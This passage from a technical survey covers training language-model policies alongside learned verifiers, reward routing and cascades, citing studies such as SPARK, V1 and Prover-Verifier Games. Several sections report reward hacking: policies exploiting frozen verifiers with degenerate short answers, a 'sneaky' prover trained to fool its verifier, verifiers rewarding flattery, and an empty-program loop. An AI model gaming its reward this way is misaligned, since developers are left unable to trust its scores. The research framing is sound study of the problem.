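Neither the passage nor the appendices on evaluation and the critic's rubrics give the critic's loss function, the share of training that comes from verifiable prompts, a comparison with a critic that Moonshot did not update, or any measurement of drift. Moonshot credits the process with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and other areas, but no experiment isolates its effect. The finished model had the highest win rate of seven models on a set of creative-writing prompts, 85.0%, with a language model as judge, but its pre-training and fine-tuning also contributed to that result.

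Moonshot uses "verifiable" broadly. Its collection of tasks with verifiable rewards includes math, logic puzzles and code with tests, but also tasks judged by other models. In some, a trained judge model looks for claims that the source text doesn't support. In others, a language model assesses whether a response follows instructions too subtle for a program to check. Moonshot does not specify which of these tasks are used to train the critic. If the judged tasks are, the critic learns partly from other learned models and can inherit their errors.

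Moonshot instead wrote fixed rules for some of the critic's known weaknesses to stop the policy from exploiting them. One rubric forbids answers that open by complimenting the user or the question, and another penalizes any sentence that explains why the answer is good. According to an appendix, these rubrics may have the side effect of favoring confident answers where a question calls for doubt. Marks on math problems would probably not correct this bias, because a checker grades only the final answer, not how confidently the policy states it.

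### Problems that teach the verifier to guess

Problems B and C produced no pairs, but they produced eight of the twelve labels for single answers. A verifier could fit all eight without reading any solutions, by learning that problems like B are easy and problems like C are hard.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) identified this bias while training a verifier for competition math at ByteDance. The model that wrote the solutions never changed, so this wasn't co-training. That model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program marked them by comparing their final answers with the reference. The verifier then read a problem and one solution, reasoned at length and gave a verdict. It earned +1 if the verdict matched the mark and −1 otherwise. Shi and Jin dropped every problem whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong, because they expected such problems to make the verifier optimistic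 about easy problems and pessimistic about hard ones.

With the filter, the verifier's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. A run without the filter did worse, and the gap widened during training. Shi and Jin chose their final checkpoint by its score on the same AIME 2024 problems, so 94.5% probably overstates the verifier's accuracy a little. This selection doesn't explain the widening gap, although there was only one run of each kind.

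The filter removes only the extreme cases. A problem with 15 right solutions and one wrong one stays in, and a verifier that always approves solutions to easy-looking problems is still right on 15 of the 16. The pair loss avoids this bias because both answers in a pair belong to the same problem, so any bonus the verifier gives to easy problems appears in both scores and cancels.

Filtering also discards more data in co-training. Groups with identical rewards, which He and colleagues found to be common in GRPO runs on math, provide no pairs. As the policy improves, it gets every attempt right on more problems, and these drop out of the verifier's training data. Moonshot selects problems of moderate difficulty for *Kimi K2*, judged by the model's success rate before reinforcement learning, because problems that are too easy or too hard give the policy little signal. A selection made once at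 the start will suit the policy less well as it learns.

Another option is to rewrite the problems during the run. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained agents together with a verifier that judges each of their actions. The agents are models that take many actions in a row to operate a computer or play a text game. When an agent succeeds at a task more than 80% of the time, a language model rewrites the task to make it harder. When the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the language model makes the task easier. The system keeps the new version only if the success rate moves in the intended direction and ends up between 20% and 80%.

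The team also proved a result that explains why this should help the verifier. As a task approaches certain success or certain failure, the training objective puts almost all its weight on one kind of verdict, so the verifier is hardly trained to recognize the other.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, task rewriting raised the verifier's accuracy on individual steps from 52.4% to 56.4% and the policy's success rate from 55.6% to 60.2%. The policy's gain may not have come through the verifier, because tasks of medium difficulty also give the policy a better signal directly.

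### Where the wrong examples come from

The simplest loop uses the policy's failures as the verifier's examples of wrong answers. This depends on the checker being right when it rejects an answer, and rule-based math checkers often aren't. Hong and colleagues designed their method around this weakness. On their benchmark, where half of the answers were correct, 96% of the rule-based checker's approvals were right, but more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes. Training a verifier on those mistaken rejections would teach it to reject correct answers.

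The method therefore relies only on the checker's approvals. For each problem, it randomly picks one of the policy's answers that the checker accepted and uses it as the correct example. A separate assistant model then rewrites that solution to arrive at a wrong answer, trying again if the checker still accepts it. The verifier trains on the two solutions using the pair loss. If the system can't build a valid pair, it skips the problem.

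Because the assistant creates the wrong answer, problem B in the example above would yield a pair, but problem C would not, since there is no correct solution to corrupt.

In this design, the policy's own wrong answers never become wrong examples for the verifier. If the policy produces an odd string that the verifier overrates, the update doesn't directly teach the verifier to reject it. The assistant writes every wrong example, so the verifier could learn to recognize the assistant's habits instead of errors.

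Neither problem seems to have done much damage, since updating the verifier prevented the collapse that the frozen one had caused. This may be because the two solutions in a pair are nearly identical except for their final answers. The verifier also sees the reference answer, so each pair would train it to compare the solution's final answer with the reference, which is the one check an exploit can't fake. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

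OpenAI researchers had earlier taken nearly the opposite approach and trained a policy to produce wrong answers that fool the verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a large model's solutions to grade-school math problems easy to check. A prompt assigns the prover, the model that writes solutions, either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. Known answers determine whether a solution is correct. The verifier is a much smaller model, and the prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

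In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from a mixture of provers, with as many right as wrong ones from each, and then the prover trains against it. At the end of the round, both models return to their starting weights. Only the verifier's training mixture carries over, with solutions from the latest prover replacing some of the older ones. The amounts of data and training stay the same, so if later verifiers are harder to fool, the cause must be the examples they saw.

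The verifier's loss is the pair loss plus a small penalty on the square of each score. The penalty keeps scores centered near zero, since the pair loss alone would let them all shift by any constant. In early tests, using cross-entropy instead led to the same overall behavior.

Later verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested each one by training new provers solely to attack it, using three reward functions. After the starting round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

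A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The team couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but suspected that a prover can predict the mistakes of a model very like itself. If so, this is a problem for systems that use the same model as policy and verifier.

A policy produces fewer wrong examples as it improves. The sneaky role makes up for this because it keeps producing them even when the helpful role solves every problem. However, although the helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, it stayed less accurate than a prover trained only to be correct. Grade-school math is also an easy test of the method, because the solutions are short and can be graded reliably.

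### From a final answer to judgement of individual steps

A checker grades only the final answer of a solution. A verifier that can identify which step went wrong is more useful, because training can then reward the policy for the good parts of a failed attempt.

In *RL Tango*, the verifier gives its verdict at the end of a written response, and the checker marks only the verdict. No one labels the steps. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of every token in a rewarded response, so the verifier's comments on individual steps also become more likely when they lead to a correct verdict.

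This supervision is loose because the reward doesn't check the verifier's judgment of individual steps. If a solution goes wrong in its fourth step, a verifier that objects to the correct second step and concludes "incorrect" earns as much as one that finds the real mistake. Over many solutions, though, finding real mistakes should lead to the right verdict more reliably than objecting to imagined ones.

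Wang and colleagues write the connection between outcome and step as a formula. The verifier votes on each step m times, with +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. If O is the outcome of the whole attempt, +1 for success and −1 for failure, the quality of a step is:

R = O + λ × (average of the m votes)

They set λ to 1 and m to 3. The reward for each vote is R times the vote. If a step in a failed attempt receives votes of +1, +1 and −1, the average is 1/3 and R is −2/3. The approving votes each get −2/3 and the disapproving vote gets +2/3, which teaches the verifier to disapprove of similar steps. In a successful attempt, the same votes would give R = 4/3, and the verifier would learn to approve.

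The outcome therefore sets the direction of the correction for every step in the attempt, even sensible steps when the attempt failed for another reason. This is partly deliberate, because the team wants a step's score to predict whether the step will lead to success, not just whether it makes sense on its own.

If all three votes approve a step in a failed attempt, R is −1 + 1 = 0, and no vote is rewarded or penalized. The algorithm also compares the votes on a step with each other before updating, so the verifier learns nothing from three identical votes, whatever R is. The correction therefore works only on steps where the verifier's votes disagree, and the verifier can't learn directly from its most confident mistakes.

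The step judgements still improved. The results below, from before the team added task rewriting, compare a frozen verifier with one that trains alongside the policy.

| | Verifier frozen | Verifier updated |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use: policy's success rate | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Computer use: verifier's accuracy on steps | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| ALFWorld: policy's success rate | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| ALFWorld: verifier's accuracy on steps | 47.0% | 52.4% |

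The policy still improved against the frozen verifier, having started at 40.4% on computer use and 39.0% in ALFWorld, whereas Hong and colleagues' policy collapsed. This is probably because the policy's reward here always includes the true outcome, so a step in a failed attempt can never receive a reward above zero, however high the verifier scores it.

### Refitted and frozen verifiers side by side

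None of these experiments alone shows how much of the benefit comes from the checker's labels and how much comes from simply updating the verifier. Reddy and Karmakar examined the effect of fresh labels in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), using a simulation small enough to run on a laptop.

Each of their 60 tasks hides a short program made of four operations, drawn from a list of six such as "add 1", "multiply by 3" and "square". A candidate program earns gold reward equal to the share of eight input-output examples that it reproduces. The verifier is a linear model that scores a program without running it, using the program's length and counts of its operations and neighboring pairs of operations. It starts with 1,000 labeled random programs for each task. In every round, the system samples 512 programs and selects the 32 that the verifier rates highest. It runs these, adds the results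 to the verifier's data and refits the verifier. A frozen verifier goes through the same rounds without learning.

Over ten rounds, the gold reward of the refitted verifier's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306, while that of the frozen verifier's top choice fell from 0.154 to 0.125. The average gap between the verifier's score and the gold reward shrank from 0.101 to 0.075 with refitting and stayed at about 0.10 without it. Refitting needs few labels because the verifier tends to select programs that it overrates, so the labels correct its worst errors. In a related test, 150 labels on the verifier's own choices improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs.

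The simulation supports a narrow conclusion, and Reddy and Karmakar describe it as a demonstration of a mechanism. It has no policy that learns, so the answers don't drift and nothing learns to exploit the verifier. Each task also has its own verifier, which gets its new labels from the task it judges. A language-model verifier in a mixed run has to generalize from one math problem to another, and then to judging a letter. When Reddy and Karmakar tried a single verifier across many real Python problems, labeling the verifier's own choices no longer had an advantage over labeling random ones. With 720 labels, it did slightly worse, scoring 0.147 against 0.170 on their measure of how well the verifier holds up as it selects from more candidates.

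They also repeated the simulation with a larger programming language, and fixed the criteria for success in advance. Refitting again gave a higher gold reward, 0.312 against 0.180 with a simple verifier and 0.358 against 0.272 with a stronger one. Of the ten claims they registered, five passed, one passed in part, three failed, and one had a criterion that they later judged invalid. One of the failed claims concerned the frozen verifier. The quality of its choices levelled off as it selected from more candidates, instead of collapsing as it had in the smaller language, so the simulation doesn't show that a frozen verifier must fail.

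Another experiment comes much closer to the loop at the start of this section. Reddy and Karmakar trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on simple Python problems, using four sources of reward. Three runs used the same linear verifier. One kept it frozen, and the other two refitted it every 25 steps on a tenth of the policy's recent answers, one using the results of running the code and the other using a language model's guesses about those results. In the fourth run, the tests set the reward directly.

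| Source of the policy's reward | Reward the policy received, end of run | Tests passed, end of run | Tests passed, best point in run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier refitted on a language model's guesses | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Verifier refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

When trained against the frozen verifier, the policy ended up writing degenerate answers of about 17 tokens that scored well but almost never worked. It kept much more of its ability when the verifier was refitted. Refitting on a language model's labels recovered a good part of the lost ability, and refitting on real test results recovered more. The language model's labels were off by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were a flawed training signal for the verifier.

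The evidence comes from one run of each kind, and a linear verifier that counts surface features is far easier to fool than a language model. Even the run that used the tests as its reward finished well below its best point, so some of the decline in the other runs may have come from something other than the verifier, such as harder problems near the end or unstable training.

The labels repaired the verifier but did not provide the early warning that Reddy and Karmakar had also hoped for. At each refit they measured how far the verifier's scores were from the test results, expecting this error to rise and fall with the gap between the learned and gold rewards. Over 15 refits, the rank correlation between the error and the gap was 0.06, close to zero. In this run, the error would not have helped a developer decide when to run more tests.

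## What changes when one model both answers and judges?

Reddy and Karmakar could refit their verifier without changing the policy because the two were separate models. When one model does both jobs, both depend on the same weights, so every correction to its judging also changes how it answers. Known answers still supply correct labels, but those labels don't control what else an update changes.

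### Why developers share weights

Using one model for both roles saves developers from training a second model, storing it and running it on every answer. *SPARK* puts the computation needed for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model at about twice that of its own method. Sharing a model also removes the lag between the two roles, because the verifier changes whenever the policy does.

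Judging takes compute even when the same model does it. If a model writes k solutions to each of N problems and judges each solution m times in separate outputs, the number of outputs rises from N × k to N × k × (1 + m), according to *FABSVer* (2026). With eight solutions per problem and one verdict each, the model produces 16 outputs per problem instead of 8. *FABSVer* avoids the extra outputs by having the model write its solution and verdict together in one output.

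Sharing weights also means that training on one task can interfere with the other. In *Soft-SVeRL*, training on answers damaged the model's judging until its verdict was always yes. Training on verdicts can likewise harm answering, since a verdict may be one word while an answer may be a whole program.

### How *SPARK* reuses marked answers

Reinforcement learning on known-answer problems normally discards the model's answers and the checker's marks after each update. *SPARK* does an ordinary GRPO update on the checker's rewards, then puts the marked answers into new prompts and trains the same model on those too.

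The new prompts set three kinds of exercise. If a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones, it can supply these:

| Exercise | What the model sees | What it should produce | Exercises from this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | The question and one answer | "Yes" or "No" | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | The question, a right answer and a wrong one | The letter of the right answer | Up to 4 |
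| Reflection | The question and a wrong answer | Corrected reasoning and a correct answer | 2 |

The exercises can show the model a final answer or the reasoning behind it. In *SPARK*'s tests, using both gave the best overall average, 57.1, compared with 55.3 for final answers alone and 56.2 for reasoning alone.

In *SPARK*, the checker sets every reward, so practice at judging can improve the model's answers only through the shared weights. The paper nevertheless describes a loop in which better judging gives the policy better rewards, which in turn produce better answers to learn judging from. The model uses its verdicts after training, when it judges its own answer and revises it until it accepts the result.

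The team trained several Qwen2.5 models. The table gives average scores for the two with 7 billion parameters, one of which also reads images. In the judging benchmarks, a model has to pick the best of several answers.

| Training | Math, image model | Judging, image model | Math, text model | Judging, text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO on answering | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
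| GRPO on judging | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on both | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| *SPARK* | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

The 9.7-point math gain reported for the image model is measured against the untrained model, and ordinary GRPO on answering already accounts for 6.1 of those points. Some of the rest seems to come from revising answers at test time, which raised the GRPO model's average from 55.2 to 56.6. *SPARK*'s 58.8 appears to include this step, which would leave about 2 points for the recycled exercises. Revision also depends on good judgement, since it cut the untrained model's average from 49.1 to 39.9.

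More than two-thirds of the text model's 5.4-point average gain in math comes from two small contest sets, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, where its scores correspond to eight more problems solved in total. The 12-point gain in judging is much stronger evidence, because no version of GRPO came close to it. GRPO on judging alone even made the text model a worse judge, which the team attributes to overfitting.

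### The same idea applied to code

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tested whether recycling also helps a model write programs. They expected it to beat training on test results alone, but it did not.

Their policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small programming model. They trained it on 311 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and held back another 100 for testing. Their main measure was pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems. They froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total. Answering and judging both updated the same adapter.

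One run used GRPO alone. The reward for a program was the share of its tests that it passed, less a penalty for syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. The other run added a second phase after the GRPO update, in which the model trained on recycled programs by supervised learning, which directly makes a given target text more likely. This phase used two exercises:

- **Comparison.** The model saw a failing program and a passing one, and the target was the letter of the passing one.
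- **Reflection.** The model saw its own failing program with the error message. The target was a passing program from the same batch or, if there was none, MBPP's reference solution.

Batjargal and Tomuro switched off single judgements, because they feared that one-word targets would interfere with writing whole programs. The added loss in the main run was:

L = 0.02 × (0.05 × comparison loss + 1.00 × reflection loss)

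Both runs reached a fifth iteration, which allows a comparison at the same stage. A server interruption ended the GRPO-only run during its sixth.

| | Before training | GRPO only, iteration 5 | With recycling, iteration 5 | With recycling, iteration 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@1 | 0.7963 | 0.7963 | 0.7707 | 0.7744 |
| Held-out MBPP pass@1 | 0.6340 | 0.6360 | 0.6280 | 0.6320 |
| Pass rate on training problems | – | 0.6723 | 0.6574 | 0.6962 |
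| KL divergence from the starting model | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |

The recycling run finished with a training pass rate of 0.6962, the highest in either run, but it solved fewer HumanEval problems than the untrained model. GRPO alone had the higher training pass rate at iteration 5, so the recycling run's final pass rate may partly reflect its extra iteration. GRPO alone also had the best HumanEval result, 0.8159 at iteration 4, but lost that gain one iteration later.

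The policy drift is much clearer than the difference in scores. At iteration 5, the KL divergence was about 34 times larger with recycling than with GRPO alone, even though the recycling run had a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.03 against 0.02). The average program written in training also shrank from 185 tokens in the first iteration to 95 in the fifth and 86 in the sixth, while it stayed near 180 with GRPO alone. The model didn't get better at repairing code either, despite the weight on reflection. It fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

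Scaling down the added loss slowed the drift but did not stop it. In a preliminary study with three iterations on 200 problems, a scale of 0.10 instead of the 0.02 above gave a KL divergence of 0.0941 and a HumanEval score of 0.7732. A scale of 0.03 with a stronger KL penalty gave 0.0136 and 0.8000. Batjargal and Tomuro then chose even gentler settings for the main run, but the divergence rose again to 0.0822 over more iterations and more data.

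Batjargal and Tomuro think the targets were too unlike one another. In math, a solution, a verdict and a correction can all take the form of some reasoning followed by an answer. In their code setup, the model had to write a full program in one exercise and a single letter in the next. That difference may explain the drift toward shorter programs, but the comparison exercise, which used the single letters, had only a twentieth of the reflection exercise's weight, so it may not be the cause. The reflection targets may also have shortened the programs, since MBPP's reference solutions are short and come without commentary. Batjargal and Tomuro acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

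The study also used only one small model and one random seed. The HumanEval gap at iteration 5 is about four problems out of 164, which different seeds could produce by chance, and the untrained model already solved 80%, which left little room to improve. The recycling run made more updates than the GRPO-only run, and no third run controlled for this, so extra training alone might account for part of the drift. Single judgements were off and reflection dominated the mixture, so the experiment tested a different mixture from the one published in *SPARK*. The results are good evidence that this mixture changed the model a lot, but weak evidence of how much harm the change did.

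Still, bad labels can't explain the result. Test results determined which program in each pair was better, and every reflection target was either a program that had passed or a reference solution. No learned verifier set any reward, so the policy couldn't gain reward by exploiting a verifier's mistakes. Correct labels ensure that the verifier learns the right verdicts, but they don't prevent its training from harming the policy through the weights they share.

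Batjargal and Tomuro would next try a separate adapter for each role on top of the same frozen model, and they know of no test of this for code. This would keep most of the memory savings, because adapters are small, and judging updates could no longer alter the policy's adapter. *FABSVer* instead loosens the restraint on drift by periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy, so that the penalty stops holding back the reward. A developer who does this needs to measure the distance from the original model separately, because the penalty no longer limits it.

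### Answers that are easy to judge

Joint training can improve code, as Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 24,000 programming problems. They trained the judging role by reinforcement learning, as they did the answering role, and added the two objectives together:

J = J_answering + λ × J_judging

For each problem, the model writes four programs, and tests mark each one as right or wrong. The same model then reads the programs in pairs and scores each one. Let v be a program's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Each program contributes 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y and 0 otherwise, and the judging reward is the average of the two contributions. If the right program gets 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If the wrong one gets 0.4 instead, the reward drops to 0.45.

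The 0.2 cutoff is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Without the cutoff, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A verifier that can't tell right from wrong would earn the same on average by guessing 0 or 1, so the reward doesn't favor a definite verdict. With the cutoff, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while guessing still earns 0.5 on average. The cutoff applies only to verdicts, but leaving it out of a version of the method that judged one program at a time also made the quality of the model's own programs collapse.

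The empty solution loop is a failure that can occur when the verifier also trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong. Empty programs are the easiest to judge, because the verifier can score them 0 without reading any code, and it earns the full judging reward for scoring two of them this way. The same model writes the programs, so it can drift into writing empty or trivially wrong ones that make judging easy.

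The judging reward depends on the verdict, not the program, so it doesn't directly reward the model for writing an empty program. It probably encourages empty programs through the shared weights. When all four programs fail, the answering objective doesn't change the weights, but the judging objective still does, and verdicts about empty programs get the highest reward. Neither objective then moves the model back towards real attempts.

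Singh and colleagues block the loop by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If every attempt at a problem fails, the verifier gets no training data or reward from it, so a pair of empty programs earns nothing. An empty program paired with a correct one is still easy to judge, so the rule doesn't entirely remove the incentive to write empty programs, but the model has to solve the problem at least once to benefit.

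With both rules in place, the jointly trained model beat one trained only to answer. Its pass@1 was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems. To keep the comparison even, Singh and colleagues allowed each model eight outputs per problem. The baseline wrote eight programs, while the joint model wrote four programs and four verdicts.

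Another experiment tested the claim that a shared verifier benefits from fresh examples. One model practiced judging on programs that the starting model had written before training began, and it did worse on all three benchmarks than the model that judged its own latest programs. Answering and judging shared weights in both runs, so the difference comes from the freshness of the examples.

These results make it unlikely that code is unsuited to joint training, as the drift study might suggest. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the amount of data, but the type of update may matter most. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of verdicts that the model has written itself. Supervised learning on recycled programs pushes the model towards fixed targets, some of which it would rarely have written, and this is likely to change the model more. Singh and colleagues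 didn't use a KL penalty, so something else kept their model's answers sound.

### Training a model only to judge

Training a model to judge answers can also improve the answers it gives. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that models rewarded for correct verdicts, but not for solving problems, solved math problems about as well as models trained in the ordinary way.

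In each step, the current model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a checker marks them. The system throws out solutions that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer, and drops any problem the model never solved. It then draws a batch of 128 solutions from a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong. The model is trained with GRPO to judge each solution, earning a reward if it agrees with the checker. The filters would also prevent a loop of empty solutions, because an empty answer never reaches the judging stage.

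The team also combined the two kinds of training. One schedule trains the model on judging for 400 steps, then on answering for 600. Another adds a phase of judging after every few steps of answering, using the solutions from those steps. For comparison, the team ran an existing method that trains both skills within every step. The table gives the average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Answering only | Judging only | Both in every step | Judging, then answering | Alternating |
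|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Training on judging alone worked about as well as training on answering alone at every model size. It also led to much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per solution after training on judging and 4,458 after training on answering. Shorter output accompanied the damage in Batjargal and Tomuro's run, but it isn't a sign of damage in itself. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring accuracy on problems outside the training set.

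The team thinks that a model trained to judge learns to notice its mistakes while it writes, and so does less pointless checking. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to finish them. The model trained on judging recovered far more often than the untrained model, while training on answering helped only slightly.

Matching ordinary training isn't always hard, though. Before any training, the smallest model got 52.2% of MATH500 problems right when the most common of its 32 answers was used. Training on answering raised this only to 54.2%, and training on judging only to 55.2%.

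Training a model to answer did not reliably make it a better judge. The models were tested on judging solutions written by a different model. Training on answering left the smallest model's judging accuracy almost unchanged at 46%, while training on judging raised it to 62%. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.2% after training on answering. The largest model gained 4.4 points from training on answering and 5.0 from training on judging, so the two skills may be less separate in bigger models.

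Alternating between training the model to answer and training it to judge beat training it only to answer at all three model sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although training only to judge did just as well at 3 billion parameters. Training both skills in every step gave the weakest result for the largest model. The team argues that answering dominates the updates when the two objectives are mixed, and that separate phases avoid this. But Singh and colleagues trained both skills in every step and their model improved, so the better schedule may depend on the task and on how the verifier is rewarded. The team set its alternating schedule by hand and tested it only on math, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

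## How are rule-based and learned rewards combined?

A mixed run has two sources of reward, a checker and a learned verifier, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. Developers get that number in three ways. Routing picks the checker or the verifier based on the type of task. A cascade runs the checker first and uses the verifier only when the checker rejects the answer or can't parse it. Fusion scores the same answer both ways and adds the results. The choice matters mostly because the verifier's false positives influence the policy to a different degree in each design.

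### Routing: one reward per task

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, write routing as a formula with two cases:

r = the checker's mark, if a program can verify the answer

r = the verifier's score, if the task is open-ended

Each answer gets its reward from either a rule or the verifier, never both. For example, four answers to a geometry problem might get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 from the rule, while four descriptions of a photo might get 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 from the verifier. The verifier's weaknesses therefore can't distort the rewards for geometry.

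Gulhane and Indurthi at Zoom tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that reads images. Of their 21,192 training examples, 16,192 had answers that a program could check, such as numbers, equations and multiple-choice letters. A ready-made reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the rest. They also tried replacing it with a 22-million-parameter model that takes much less compute and measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer. The table averages their three math benchmarks and lists two general-reasoning benchmarks separately.

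| Source of reward | Math average | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.3 | 47.8 | 31.1 |
| Reward model for every task | 42.3 | 47.8 | 31.9 |
| Checker, with similarity scores for open-ended tasks | 43.8 | 46.3 | 31.8 |
| Checker, with the reward model for open-ended tasks | 45.1 | 48.0 | 32.1 |

Routing beat the reward model alone by almost 3 points in math. It scored 45.1 with a small extra reward for correct formatting and 44.4 without it. Gulhane and Indurthi think the reward model preferred wordy explanations to correct ones, which would explain why a checker did better on math. The scores are averages over three training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than in most of these studies. But all their benchmarks have reference answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the policy got better at open-ended tasks, the only ones where routing relies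 on the reward model.

### Scores on different scales

A checker gives 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores may have no fixed range. One reward model that Meta used for math gave average scores of over 40 late in a run. When a run sends some tasks to a checker and others to a reward model, this difference in scale can make one kind of task count for much more than another.

Suppose four answers to a math problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and a reward model gives four condolence letters 12, 4, 4 and 12. If the algorithm subtracts only each group's mean, the advantages are ±0.5 for the math answers and ±4 for the letters, so each letter has eight times as much weight in the policy update. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes all eight advantages +1 or −1. Changing a verifier's scores from s to a × s + b, with a above zero, doesn't change the advantages, because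 subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a.

Gulhane and Indurthi left out the division because it makes a prompt's weight depend on its difficulty. Their formula therefore does not equalize the scales of the checker and the reward model.

Normalizing within each prompt doesn't remove verifier biases that vary between answers to the same prompt, though. Suppose four letters deserve scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the verifier adds 4 points to any letter that flatters the reader. The bonus cancels if all four letters flatter, but if only the worst one does, the scores become 6, 5, 4 and 7. After normalization the advantages are about +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 and +1.34, so training reinforces the worst letter most. Rescaling can't prevent this because it uses only the verifier's own scores, and detecting the error requires outside information.

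### Routing in a large model

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a routed system with more branches. StepFun separates tasks with verifiable rewards from those without. Among the verifiable tasks, rule-based checkers mark logic, code and instruction following, while learned models verify science and math. StepFun chose learned verifiers for these two subjects because they beat a standard rule-based math checker by 2.0% on average in a 450-step test on an internal model.

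For tasks without verifiable rewards, a reward model reasons about the policy's answer and a fixed reference answer and estimates how likely the policy's answer is to win. StepFun converts this estimate into a win rate under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength s and uses the same σ function as the pair loss:

P(answer wins) = σ(s_answer − s_reference)

The result lies between 0 and 1, like a checker's marks, which reduces the problem of scale. However, a fixed reference distinguishes answers less well as the policy improves. An answer as strong as the reference has a win rate of 0.50, and one stronger by 1 has a win rate of 0.73. Once the policy's answers are stronger than the reference by 3 and 4, their win rates are 0.95 and 0.98, so the same difference in strength produces a much smaller difference in reward. The reference would then need replacing.

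StepFun also built some rules into the learned branch. The reward model lowers its confidence in overlong answers. Answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero. A second model, MetaRM, reduces the reward model's own training reward when the reward model picks the right answer for a bad reason. Over 200 steps, adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark.

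The report's sections on rewards and hyperparameters list batch sizes for three kinds of task: 256 prompts with 16 answers each for reasoning, 512 with 8 for human preferences, and 128 with 8 for tool use. They don't give the number of batches of each kind, so readers can't work out the mixing ratio.

### Cascades: a second opinion on rejected answers

Routing leaves the checker's false negatives in place, such as a rejection of 45° when the reference answer is π/4. A cascade tries to recover these correct answers:

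r = 1, if the checker accepts the answer

r = the verifier's verdict (1 or 0), if the checker rejects it

Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and the checker accepts 43 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The verifier then judges the other 57 answers and accepts 4 of the 7 remaining right ones and 1 of the 50 wrong ones. In total, the cascade accepts 47 right answers and 1 wrong one. Recall, the share of right answers that are accepted, rises from 86% to 94%, while precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, falls only from 100% to 98%.

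The verifier in a cascade usually receives the reference answer and checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to it. Cascades are therefore useful for known-answer problems whose answers are hard to match by rule, but not for open-ended tasks.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied the importance of recall, the share of correct answers a checker accepts, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. On their math data, three popular rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but their recall was as low as 78% on one hard dataset. Recall was lower for stronger models because they solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write down. On a general-science dataset, a widely used checker from Hugging Face accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

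Training Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with GRPO, using only the Hugging Face checker, raised its average on six math benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. A cascade that added an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the verifier raised the average to 57.3 but took about 26% more training time. The gap between the two setups remained with more training.

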